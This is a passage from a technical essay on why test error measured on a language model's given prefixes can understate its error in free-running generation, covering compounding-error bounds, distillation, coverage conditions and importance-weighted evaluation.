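The system never writes a B, so the two surrogates make the same predictions on every prefix in its text, and anything a tester calculates from the test record is the same for both. At T = 1,000, any guaranteed upper bound on free-running error calculated from that record must therefore be at least 0.90 for both surrogates, and any estimate would be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. The off-policy score is one-ninetieth of the stuck surrogate's free-running error and ten times the returning surrogate's.

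The record does settle how soon the surrogate first departs. Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, a benchmark that scores models both under teacher forcing and in free running, write the probability of reproducing a whole sequence as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{exact copy})=\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-\epsilon_j).$$

Here ε_j is the probability of an error at step j given that all earlier symbols were right, so every factor is conditional on a correct prefix. Both surrogates reproduce 100 steps exactly with probability 0.37 and 1,000 steps with probability 0.00004. They differ only in what they do after the first error, which the formula does not cover.

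Training on the system's text cannot distinguish them either, because both have the same loss. Which one a developer ends up with therefore depends on the architecture, the starting weights and whatever the network learned before. To tell them apart, a tester has to give them a prefix containing a B, and in this example one such prefix is enough.

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) observed something close to this in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*. They trained networks to imitate an expert that controls a simulated two-legged walker, with runs of 1,000 steps. They made the task as easy as they could, with plenty of demonstrations, no randomness in the expert or the physics, and an imitator of the same type as the expert. The error on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly during training, but the quality of the imitator's walking varied greatly, even between networks one training update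 apart. Unlike the stuck and returning surrogates, these networks did not have exactly equal scores, but nobody could have used the held-out error to pick out the ones that walked well.

Block and colleagues found a milder version in a 270-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. Given an opening in which a boy and his dog both want a ball, the model wrote a quarrel at training step 15,035, an agreement to share at step 15,036, and a quarrel again by step 15,040. Neither story is a worse copy than the other. They measured disagreement between the texts because there was no agreed measure of quality. Averaging the weights over many updates made both the walker and the language model more stable.

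### Would a larger test set help?

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the error on given prefixes, but it does not measure the error on prefixes the surrogate generates. If a tester estimates the stuck surrogate's error by counting wrong draws, 10,000 test steps give 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.001, and a million steps reduce the standard error to about 0.0001. The error in free running over 1,000 steps is still 0.90.

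Survey researchers call this the big data paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records from 2021. The survey with a median sample of 25,000 was off by 37% on average, and the one with a median sample of 2,700 by 14%, because the larger sample was less representative. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) similarly concludes from a theorem that no amount of labelled data from the original distribution can make up for having no sample from the new one.

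A larger test can reveal the fault, but only if the system itself sometimes makes the surrogate's mistakes. If it seldom does, the test needs a lot of text. Suppose the system wrote a B once per million tokens and then went back to A. A test on 100,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 100 Bs, and the stuck surrogate would be wrong at every step after each of them. A tester who listed the worst prefixes would find the fault, but the average error would rise only from 0.01 to about 0.0105.

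### Are real models too smooth for this?

The other objection is that the stuck surrogate is contrived, because a trained network should treat AAAB much like AAAA, so a small error on one should mean a small error on the other. This may often be true, but it assumes that a slight change in a prefix only slightly changes the gap between the system's prediction and the surrogate's. Making that assumption exact enough to test requires a measure of distance between prefixes, a limit on how fast the gap changes with distance, and a limit on how far the surrogate's prefixes get from the given ones. For text, even distance is hard to define, since adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and can reverse what should come next.

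In robotics, where positions and forces vary continuously, smoothness is easier to define but too weak to bound the error in use. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) considered a smooth, deterministic expert in a stable environment, where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast. They proved that even a smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This proof also uses two cases that the demonstrations cannot distinguish. Two environments, each with its own expert, fit the same demonstrations, and a policy that imitates well enough for one destabilises the other.

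Simchowitz and colleagues note that with discrete tokens, errors compound at most polynomially, as in the T²ε limit, rather than exponentially. They also show that ordinary imitation works in the continuous case if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, but someone would have to check that the data meet this condition.

Smoothness in the surrogate can even cause errors, if the system is not smooth. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a common type of Transformer copies long bit strings of some pattern with high confidence under greedy decoding, there are other long strings that it fails to copy, even though their perplexity is almost the same. In the paper's experiments, one string was a row of zeros and the other was the same row ending in a 1. The rule the model should imitate depends entirely on the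 last bit, but in a long enough row that bit hardly changes the model's predictions, so the model is likely to write another 0.

A small change in a model's predictions can also change the generated text abruptly, because the program has to pick one token at each step. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the internal representation of a prompt and found that the resulting runs diverged in sudden jumps. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, which round slightly differently. With greedy decoding, between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the task. For one small model, half of the outputs that differed split where the top two tokens were exactly tied in one of the formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism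 in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that rounding differences between hardware set-ups made one reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition vary with a standard deviation of up to 9%.

A model can generate different text and still reach the same result. Du and colleagues compared the two formats on programming problems using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only 26% of its outputs were identical token for token, but 98% agreed on whether the program passed its tests. On school maths problems with the same model, changing the format turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 19% of cases. The weights were the same in every run, so how much a departure affected the result depended on the task.

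## What follows when the test prefixes come from the system itself

When the test prefixes come from the system's own text, the per-step errors set an upper bound on how much the surrogate's whole responses can differ from the system's. This bound grows with response length, at a rate that depends on how the tester measures error and what counts as harm.

### From nats per token to a difference in outcomes

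By the chain rule, the forward KL values along the system's text add up to the forward KL between whole responses. Pinsker's inequality turns that sum into a bound on total variation. With an average of k nats per token over T tokens,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)_{\text{whole responses}}\le\sqrt{\frac{kT}{2}}.$$

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for scores between 0 and 1, the total variation equals the largest possible gap in average score.

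At an average of 0.001 nats per token, the bound is 0.22 for 100 tokens. At 2,000 tokens it reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation, so it rules nothing out. The sharper Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives 0.93 there, which is hardly more useful. To guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points over 1,000 tokens, the average would have to be at most 0.000005 nats per token.

The true difference can lie anywhere below a bound, so a vacuous bound is not evidence of a bad copy. The compressed model that O'Neill and Reid tested had an error of 0.059 nats per token. At that rate, Pinsker's bound would have been vacuous after 34 tokens even if the original model had written the test text, yet the copy was about as accurate as the original on the maths problems, which shows that the difference can be far below the bound.

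Two invented surrogates show how different errors can both measure 0.001 nats per token. The first copies a system that chooses between "big" and "large" with equal probability at every step, but the surrogate picks "big" 52.2% of the time. The second is a milder stuck surrogate, which has a 0.001 chance of leaving the system's path at each step.

| Tokens | Pinsker bound | Actual total variation, "big"/"large" | Actual total variation, stuck |
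|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

At 2,000 tokens, someone who counted the "big"s could correctly guess which model wrote a response 84% of the time, but the meaning would be the same either way. The stuck surrogate would have gone permanently wrong in 86% of its responses. So even with the exact total variation, a tester can't tell whether a difference matters.

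It is at least possible to estimate that total variation without Pinsker's inequality. Teacher forcing already gives the probability of each complete response y under both models, and

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)\right].$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 responses from the system give a standard error of at most 0.016, regardless of their length. For long free-form text, the estimate will often be close to 1 because small differences in wording add up. For short answers, the estimate makes better use of the same test data than an average KL does.

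### Exact reproduction of a fixed output

Some systems, such as a model under greedy decoding, have only one response to each prompt. If the surrogate only has to reproduce that response exactly, as when copying an account number, a test on the system's text can show whether it does. Teacher forcing supplies all the correct prefixes that the product formula from Chen and colleagues requires, and nothing the surrogate does after its first mistake affects the result.

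If the surrogate samples its tokens, it copies a response exactly with probability e^(−L), where L is its total log loss on that response. An average loss of 0.001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens gives a probability of 37%. Under greedy decoding, the surrogate copies the response exactly if and only if its top choice is correct at every step of the teacher-forced run, apart from the ties and rounding differences that Du and colleagues found.

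The tester should also count the responses that contain no errors, because the average accuracy over many prompts does not determine how many responses the surrogate reproduces exactly. Suppose a tester checks 100 prompts with 1,000-token responses, and the surrogate's top choice is correct at 99.9% of the steps. That leaves 100 errors. If each response contains one error, the surrogate reproduces no response exactly. If all 100 errors fall in a single response, it reproduces the other 99 exactly.

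### Where the factor of T² comes from

In most tasks, the harm from a departure from the system's text depends on the rest of the response. Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound covers the worst case. One way to derive it is to run the system and the surrogate side by side from the same prompt, coordinating their draws so that their tokens match as often as possible.

As long as the two texts agree, the surrogate's prefix is also a prefix of the system's text. The chance that they first split at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the average total variation at that step on the system's prefixes. After a split at step t, there are T − t + 1 steps on which the costs can differ, by at most 1 each. Writing J for the expected total cost and ε for the average of the ε_t,

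$$J(q)-J(p)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which a split can happen, and the other from the number of steps a split can spoil. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the learner's cost is (1 − εT) times the expert's cost plus T²ε, which equals the limit when the expert's cost is zero.

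The sum in the middle is more informative than T²ε and requires no extra data. With T = 100 and an average error of 0.001, the ε_t add up to 0.1. The bound on the added cost is then 10 if all the error falls on the first token, 5.05 if it is spread evenly, and 0.1 if it all falls on the last token. Reporting the error at each position can therefore give a tighter guarantee than reporting only the average.

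The quadratic growth also assumes that penalties add up step by step. For a total score with range R, Foster and colleagues give a bound of RTε, up to a constant. If a response can only pass or fail, R is 1 and the bound is Tε, or 0.1 in this example.

This bound on pass rates and Pinsker's both hold, so the tester can use whichever is smaller. For the mild stuck surrogate at 100 tokens, the summed total variation is 0.10 and Pinsker's bound is 0.22. For the "big"/"large" surrogate, the total variation is 0.022 per step, so the sum is 2.2, which is vacuous because pass rates can't differ by more than 1, while Pinsker's bound is still 0.22. Summed total variation suits a system that is nearly certain of each token better than one that often chooses among several, for which Pinsker's KL-based bound is the better choice.

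### Errors on the surrogate's own prefixes, and recovery from them

If the tester measures error on the surrogate's prefixes instead, the bound on the total loss can grow in proportion to T, the number of tokens in the response. Ross and colleagues prove this by having the surrogate generate the first t tokens and the system generate the rest. As t increases from 0 to T, the response goes from being generated entirely by the system to being generated entirely by the surrogate.

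Raising t by one changes which model writes a single token. The surrogate writes the prefix before that token, and the system completes the response after it either way. If replacing one token can add at most u to the expected total cost, the change adds at most u times the chance that the two models choose different tokens at that point. Summed over all T changes, the increase is at most uTε, where ε is now the average error on the surrogate's own prefixes.

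Foster and colleagues call u the recoverability parameter (and write it μ). For a system that always writes one particular token a* after a given prefix,

$$u=\max_{t,\;y_{<t},\;a}\Big[C(y_{<t},a)-C(y_{<t},a^{*})\Big].$$

Here C is the expected cost from step t to the end if the system writes everything after the token shown. A small u means that the system can recover from any stray token with little added cost. If one token can spoil everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues note that u stays bounded if the effects of a mistake die away quickly when the expert is in control. If the effects shrink by 10% per step, for example, u is on the order of 10 for any horizon.

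Recoverability is a property of the system and the task, so it does not show whether the surrogate recovers. In the AAAA example, suppose each B adds 1 to the loss. The system would write A after any stray B, so u = 1. Over 100 steps, the stuck surrogate's average error on its own prefixes is 0.37, so the linear bound is 37 Bs, which matches the expected number. A tester who put the off-policy error of 0.01 into the same formula would expect only one B. The bound requires the on-policy error, which cannot be inferred from a small u.

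DAgger trains a surrogate to have a low on-policy error. In its general form, a mixture of the system and the current surrogate generates each round's text, and the system's share shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the surrogates trained has an error of at most ε_N + O(1/T) on its own prefixes, where ε_N is the error of the best single model in the class on the prefixes from all rounds. The training method guarantees that the surrogates' average error, each on its own prefixes, is close to ε_N, and at least one surrogate must have an error no higher than the average. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. The guarantee also may not hold for the last surrogate, so the developer has to select one by validation.

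*O$^2$PD* (2026) tested how well a language model can recover from another model's mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 85.8% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it had to continue from the student's partial solutions, and it fell further as those partial solutions got longer.

*Meet Students Where They Are* reports a larger effect. A Qwen3-4B teacher was 48.50 points more accurate than its student when both started from the prompt, but only 9.87 points more accurate when it took over after 90% of the student's response. Some of those responses may have been impossible to correct by then, but training the teacher further to continue the student's text raised its lead to 35.19 points. Much of the loss therefore came from the original teacher's weakness on unfamiliar prefixes. Neither experiment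 measures u, which concerns a single token, but they show that a strong system can be poor at recovery, so a tester would have to check whether u is small.

### Does learning from recorded text have to get worse with length?

For years, researchers used the T²ε bound to argue against training on recorded demonstrations alone. Foster and colleagues replied that the bound describes what can result from a given per-step error, and that training with log loss directly controls the distribution over whole responses. Their main results assume realizability, meaning that the class of candidate models includes one that matches the system exactly.

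They measure the distance between whole responses by squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all responses of (√p − √q)². It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common. If a learner picks the model with the lowest log loss on n recorded responses from a finite class Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2(p,q)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon T does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate models, 10,000 recorded responses and δ = 0.05, the squared distance is at most 0.0034. Total variation is never more than the square root of this, so pass rates can differ by at most 5.8 percentage points. If the system always writes the same response to a given prompt, a stronger theorem lowers this limit to 1.4 points. Both limits are the same for responses of 10 tokens as for responses of 10,000. The argument also extends to infinite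 classes, such as neural networks, if another measure of the class's size replaces the number of models.

The AAAA example helps explain why length makes no difference. An error of 0.01 per step does more damage over a longer response, but each recorded response also contains more evidence against the surrogate that makes the error. The system gives its own text probability 1, while the stuck surrogate gives it 0.99^T. Each recorded response therefore gives about 1 nat of evidence for the system at T = 100 and 10 nats at T = 1,000. A learner that could choose the true system would do so after very few responses.

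The proof for a system with one fixed response uses a related fact. The chance that the surrogate differs from the system somewhere in the response is the same whichever of them supplies the prefixes, because the prefixes are identical until the first difference. A tester can therefore measure this chance on the system's prefixes, and the result also holds for the surrogate's. This is not true of an average over steps, because it also counts the steps after the first difference.

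This result holds only if the class does not grow quickly with T, as it would if the model had separate weights for every step. If the system is random and penalties add up at every step, the number of responses needed can still grow as T². In that worst case, letting the learner consult the system during training, as in DAgger, would not help. Under a recoverability condition, the number grows only linearly in T.

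Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, so that an exact copy was possible. The shortfall in reward did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walker or the Atari game BeamRider, once they had scaled rewards to keep the expert's total constant. It did grow in a task that required closing nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, since longer bracket strings appeared to require a more complex network.

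None of this makes a surrogate's measured score more reassuring, because an error of 0.01 per step is still consistent with both a surrogate that gets stuck and one that returns. Foster and colleagues' theorem applies earlier, to the learning itself. It predicts that a learner that has enough data and a model class containing the system should not end up with an error that large over 1,000 steps.

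### When the student cannot match the teacher

A distilled student is usually smaller than its teacher and may be unable to match it exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied this case, which statisticians call misspecification. They found that next-token training can produce a model whose error is larger than that of the best model in the class by a factor of order T, and that more data does not remove this gap. In their example, the best model's squared Hellinger distance from the system is at most ε², but the trained model's is of order ε²T, until it reaches a constant.

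A simplified case shows how this can happen. A system starts 99.9% of its responses with A and the rest with X. After A it writes 1,000 more As, and after X it writes 1,000 Cs. The developer has only two students to choose from. The lopsided student copies the system perfectly except that it gives each C a probability of 0.368. The drifting student copies the system perfectly except that it gives each of the later As a probability of 0.9991.

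| Student | Forward KL, whole responses | Total variation, whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Drifting | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Next-token training minimises forward KL, so with enough data it favours the drifting student, which goes wrong in 59% of its responses, over the lopsided student, which goes wrong in 0.1%. This is because each of the lopsided student's rare failures carries a penalty of 1,000 nats. The penalty grows with the length of the response, although the failures become no more frequent.

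Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that the factor for next-token training is at most about T ln W / δ. Here W is the largest ratio between the system's probability for a token and a candidate's probability for the same token, and δ is again the chance that the guarantee fails. A different method, the ρ-estimator, avoids the growth with T by comparing candidates on whole responses and limiting how much any one response can count. But it requires solving a difficult min-max problem, which makes it impractical for large models.

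They also show that a broad family of methods based on per-step losses cannot avoid a factor of order T, even with unlimited data. The construction behind this result uses a separate model for every step, and the best model's error is 2^(−T), which is negligible for any long response. The example for ordinary log loss is more worrying in practice because the errors there can be large.

Distillation allows a partial remedy because the developer can look up the teacher's probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues propose mixing a small share of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm during training. This caps the penalty for any one token and so removes the dependence on W, but it adds a logarithmic factor and leaves the factor of T.

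Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, dispute the interpretation. They prove that next-token training, measured by forward KL between whole responses, comes within a constant factor of the best model in the class at any length T, plus an error from limited data. They show that this second error must grow in proportion to T, but more data can reduce it. They conclude that the factor of T in the earlier result comes from the choice of Hellinger distance.

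The two theorems are compatible. In the example, the drifting student is better by forward KL and far worse by total variation. Which result matters depends on what the developer wants from the student. Forward KL suits applications such as data compression, where the student must not assign a very low probability to anything the system does. If the student will answer questions and people will judge each answer, total variation is closer to what they care about, and the warning from Rohatgi and colleagues applies. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to turn their guarantee into one about outcomes, but in this example it gives upper limits of 0.67 for the drifting student and 0.71 for the lopsided one, which is still the wrong order by total variation.

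These theorems concern learning, but the example also applies to evaluation. A tester who ranked the two students by average KL on the system's own text would choose the wrong one. Using the same test data, the tester could choose correctly by averaging max(0, 1 − q(y)/p(y)) over the responses, which would give 0.001 for the lopsided student and 0.59 for the other. Listing the KL for each response would also show that the lopsided student fails only after X, though a tester would need several thousand responses to see more than a few such failures.

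### Continuous actions

The bounds so far grow at most as T², but they depend on the surrogate being able to match the system's choice exactly. That is reasonable for tokens but not for real-valued actions such as steering angles. An imitator that is always within a thousandth of a degree of the expert may never match it exactly. If so, its error rate, counted as the share of actions that differ, is 1, and the T²ε bound is vacuous for every T. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple case in which a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n from n examples, while its expected error rate, counted this way, stays at 1.

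The natural alternative is to measure the distance between actions. Using that measure, Simchowitz and colleagues proved the exponential growth described earlier. Their lower bound on the worst-case added cost is proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's demonstrations, up to a ceiling that depends on the imitator's smoothness. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The bound applies to any method that learns only from the demonstrations and produces a smooth policy that is deterministic or adds the same kind of noise everywhere.

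Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of the kind used in the proof, which is stable until an imitator destabilises it. An ordinary imitator did worse in the long run than random inputs or no control at all. Both alternatives caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate.

Stability under the imitator's own control would restore a useful bound. Suppose the effect of a disturbance after k steps is at most Cρᵏ times its original size, with ρ < 1, and the imitator's action changes by at most L times any change in the state. For costs that vary smoothly, the added total cost is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the summed error on the expert's demonstrations. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the multiplier is 30 at any horizon. But the demonstrations alone cannot establish this stability. That requires knowing how the environment responds to the imitator, for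 example from a reliable physical model. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the environment is unstable without control, exponential growth in error can be unavoidable for any method that learns only from demonstrations.

The lower limit for stable environments need not apply to more flexible policies. In the same simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, accumulated less error than the ordinary imitator. Having it commit to several actions at a time reduced the error further.

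Another option is to divide the range of actions into bins and treat each bin as a token, as many transformer-based robot models do. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that with log loss, the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the environment damps small disturbances and nearby states lead to nearly the same action probabilities. A deterministic policy whose action merely changes gradually as the state changes does not meet the second condition, and they show that the harm can still grow exponentially in that case.

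The rounding error does not shrink with more data. A learned set of action codes can have a small average rounding error on the expert's demonstrations and still break the smoothness condition, leading to large losses in use. Evenly spaced bins are safer in this respect.

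## Coverage, reweighting and direct sampling

The bounds so far apply only when the system generated the test text. A tester may instead have other text, such as a public corpus or the logs of an older model. A bound is still possible if the test covers the prefixes that occur in use, meaning that it includes each of them with enough probability.

### Three versions of coverage

Write r(h) for the probability of a prefix h in the test, q(h) for its probability in the surrogate's free-running text, and d(h) for the per-step error there. The ratio w(h) = q(h)/r(h) is the number of times likelier the prefix is in use than in the test. If this ratio never exceeds C, then

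$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}[d(h)]=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim r}[w(h)\,d(h)]\le C\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim r}[d(h)].$$

The on-policy error is therefore at most C times the off-policy error. If C is 5 and the off-policy error is 0.01, the on-policy error is at most 0.05. The bound holds even when the error has no upper limit, so it also applies to KL divergence. In the earlier two-step example, C is 1,000, and the second-step KL is exactly 1,000 times larger on the surrogate's prefixes.

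A single prefix can make C enormous even if the surrogate almost never writes it. The chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_r[w²] − 1, averages over prefixes instead of taking the worst one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an error between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}[d(h)]\le\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim r}[d(h)]}.$$

This condition is easier to meet, because 1 + χ² is never more than C, but the bound is looser. If 1 + χ² is 4, an off-policy error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.2, whereas C = 4 would give 0.04.

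A third version allows the ratio to exceed C on a small share δ of the prefixes the surrogate generates. If error is measured from 0 to 1, the on-policy error is then at most C times the off-policy error, plus δ. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar measure in the opposite direction, the share of source texts that are at least N times less likely under a trained model than under the source. In its graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence between whole texts grew in proportion to length, but this share did not grow.

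### How the ratio grows with length

The probability of a prefix is a product over its tokens, so the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test is also a product. If every token is 1.05 times as likely in use as in the test, the whole text is about 130 times as likely after 100 tokens and 39 billion times after 500. With C = 130, any off-policy error above 0.008 makes the bound on total variation vacuous.

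Even a very good surrogate has this problem. For example, the earlier "big"/"large" surrogate writes "big" 52.2% of the time instead of 50%, and the worst prefix for C is a text containing only "big"s.

| Tokens | C | 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 6.9 |
| 5,000 | 3 × 10⁹³ | 16,000 |

The chi-squared version is far more forgiving, but it also grows exponentially as long as each token adds a little divergence.

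### Importance weighting

The coverage bounds assume the worst about where the errors fall. A tester who can calculate w(h) for each test prefix can estimate the on-policy error itself, by a method called importance weighting. For test text from the system, the steps are:

1. Run both models over each text under teacher forcing and record the probability each gives to every token.
2. At each position t, multiply the ratios for the tokens before it:

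$$w_t=\prod_{s<t}\frac{q(y_s\mid y_{<s})}{p(y_s\mid y_{<s})}.$$

3. Multiply the per-step error at position t by w_t.
4. Average the results over the texts.

Reweighting gives the correct on-policy error on average without generating anything from the surrogate. After "I took a", the system writes "walk" 10% of the time and the surrogate 40%, so the prefix "I took a walk" gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The total variation between the two after that prefix is 0.4. The unweighted average at this step is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the weighted average is 0.1 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is the on-policy error, since the surrogate reaches the prefix 40% of the time.

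Reweighting adds noise, because a few texts with large weights can dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many direct draws from the surrogate would give an equally noisy average. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that for N texts it is about N/(1 + χ²). In the "walk" example, 1 + χ² is 2, so 1,000 weighted texts are equivalent to about 500 direct draws.

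Now suppose the chi-squared divergence is 0.02 at every token, as it is when the surrogate writes "big" 57% of the time and the system 50%. Over 500 tokens, 1 + χ² is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, so a million texts are worth only about 50 drawn directly from the surrogate. According to a bound in the same paper, it would take 32 million texts to guarantee a typical error of 0.05 in the estimate. If the texts were drawn directly from the surrogate, 100 would be enough.

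That guarantee covers the worst case, and the usual requirement is smaller. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that the number of samples needed is roughly e^KL, where KL is the reverse KL between whole texts. In the example this is 5 nats, so about 150 samples are needed. Their theorem leaves a margin for the spread of the log weights, which here is a factor of about 23 either way. The requirement still grows exponentially with length, and at 5,000 tokens it would be about e⁵⁰.

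They also warn against judging the estimate by the sample variance. In the 500-token example, the median text has a weight of about 0.006. Only about one text in 700 has a weight above 100, but these texts carry more than half of the total weight. A sample of 200 texts will probably contain none of them, and its effective sample size will then be misleadingly high. The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1. If it is far below 1, the sample is probably missing the texts with the largest weights.

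### Weights for each step

Step 2 uses only the tokens before position t. The simplest form of importance weighting gives every position the weight of the entire text, so the estimate for the first few tokens is as noisy as the one for the last. Per-step weights keep the estimates for early positions usable. The table shows the effective sample size of 10,000 texts at different positions if the chi-squared divergence is 0.02 per token.

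| Position | 1 + χ² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 1,400 |
| 200 | 51 | 190 |
| 300 | 370 | 27 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 0.5 |

A tester could therefore report a reasonable estimate of on-policy error for the first 200 tokens and state that the data do not support an estimate for the rest.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that per-step weights do not always reduce the noise in a total. Suppose a gain of 1 at one step is always followed by a loss of 1 at the next, so the total is always zero. Applying a single weight to both steps keeps the total at zero, but applying different weights makes it nonzero. The paper also gives conditions under which per-step weights do reduce the noise.

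Per-step weights do not remove the exponential growth either. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that their mean squared error can be of order 2^H over H steps. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), when there are very many possible states, no estimator can in general avoid an exponential requirement without further assumptions. Text has very many possible states because every prefix is a different state.

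### When the weights are unknown or do not exist

Computing the weight requires the probability of the test text under its source, which nobody knows for text written by people. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that neither KL nor their coverage measure can be estimated for such text, and that distillation is an exception because the teacher's log probabilities are available. A tester could train another language model to approximate the human source, but its errors would also multiply across tokens. An error of 0.01 nats per token, always in the same direction, changes the weight of a 500-token text by a factor of about 150.

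The recorded probabilities may be unreliable even for a model. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared a hosted Llama model with itself, using the same prompt and a different random seed. All the weights should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26% of the actual one. They suspect differences in tokenization and in the provider's calculations. They also found that the major closed providers did not offer teacher forcing for their chat models, so they could not compute the weights for those models.

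If the test gives zero probability to prefixes that the surrogate writes, the weights for those prefixes are undefined. The stuck surrogate, for example, has a 0.37 chance of still being on the system's path after 100 steps, so every test text has a weight of 0.37 at the next step. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the actual one and does not reveal the missing prefixes.

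The average weight reveals the problem because it falls short of 1 by 0.63, the probability that the surrogate has left the system's path. The weighted error on the path is 0.37 × 0.01, or about 0.004, and the unseen prefixes can add anything from 0 to 0.63. The stuck surrogate's error is at the top of this range and the returning surrogate's is at the bottom. The shortfall shows how much of the surrogate's text the test misses, but not what the surrogate does there. If the tester rescales the weights to average 1, as many estimators do, the shortfall is no longer visible.

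### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a second model, m, that predicts the per-step error at any prefix:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}[m(h)]+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim r}\big[w(h)\,(d(h)-m(h))\big].$$

The first term averages the predicted error over text from the surrogate. The second uses the weighted test data to correct the prediction. Suppose m predicts an error of 0.3 after "I took a walk", where the true error is 0.4, and correctly predicts 0 after "I took a long". The first term is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the correction is 0.1 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which add up to the correct 0.16. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. Jiang and Li applied the idea to sequential decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

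If the predictions are good, the correction is small and the weights add little noise. The estimator needs the system's predictions only on the test text, so a tester who can run the surrogate but no longer has the system can still use it. But where the test has no overlap with use, the estimate depends entirely on how well m extrapolates, and no test data can correct m's errors there.

*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) avoids the long product by using the ratio of how often two policies visit each state. This works well when a robot or game returns to similar states by many routes. In text, the state is the entire prefix, which has only one route to it, so the ratio of visits is the same product.

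Landesberg and Narayan compared these methods on almost 5,000 prompts. They had logged responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and wanted to rank it and four other set-ups by response quality. They also smoothed the weights to make them more even. The last column gives the share of logged responses that are typical of the other set-up, using a cut-off that includes 90% of that set-up's own responses.

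| Set-up | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, smoothed | Typical logged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

The estimates put pairs of set-ups in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though the smoothed weights looked excellent. Smoothing makes the weights more even but doesn't add the missing kinds of response. Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged text only if at least 70% of it is typical, a threshold they tuned for their own benchmark. They could not separate the effect of poor overlap from that of unreliable probabilities. Scoring newly generated responses gave the right order 94.4% of the time, and the doubly robust estimator, which also used new responses,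 gave it 94.1% of the time.

### Running the surrogate

If the system is still available, the simplest solution is to have the surrogate generate complete responses to prompts like those expected in use, then run the system over those responses under teacher forcing. Averaging the per-step errors gives the on-policy error without weights or a coverage assumption.

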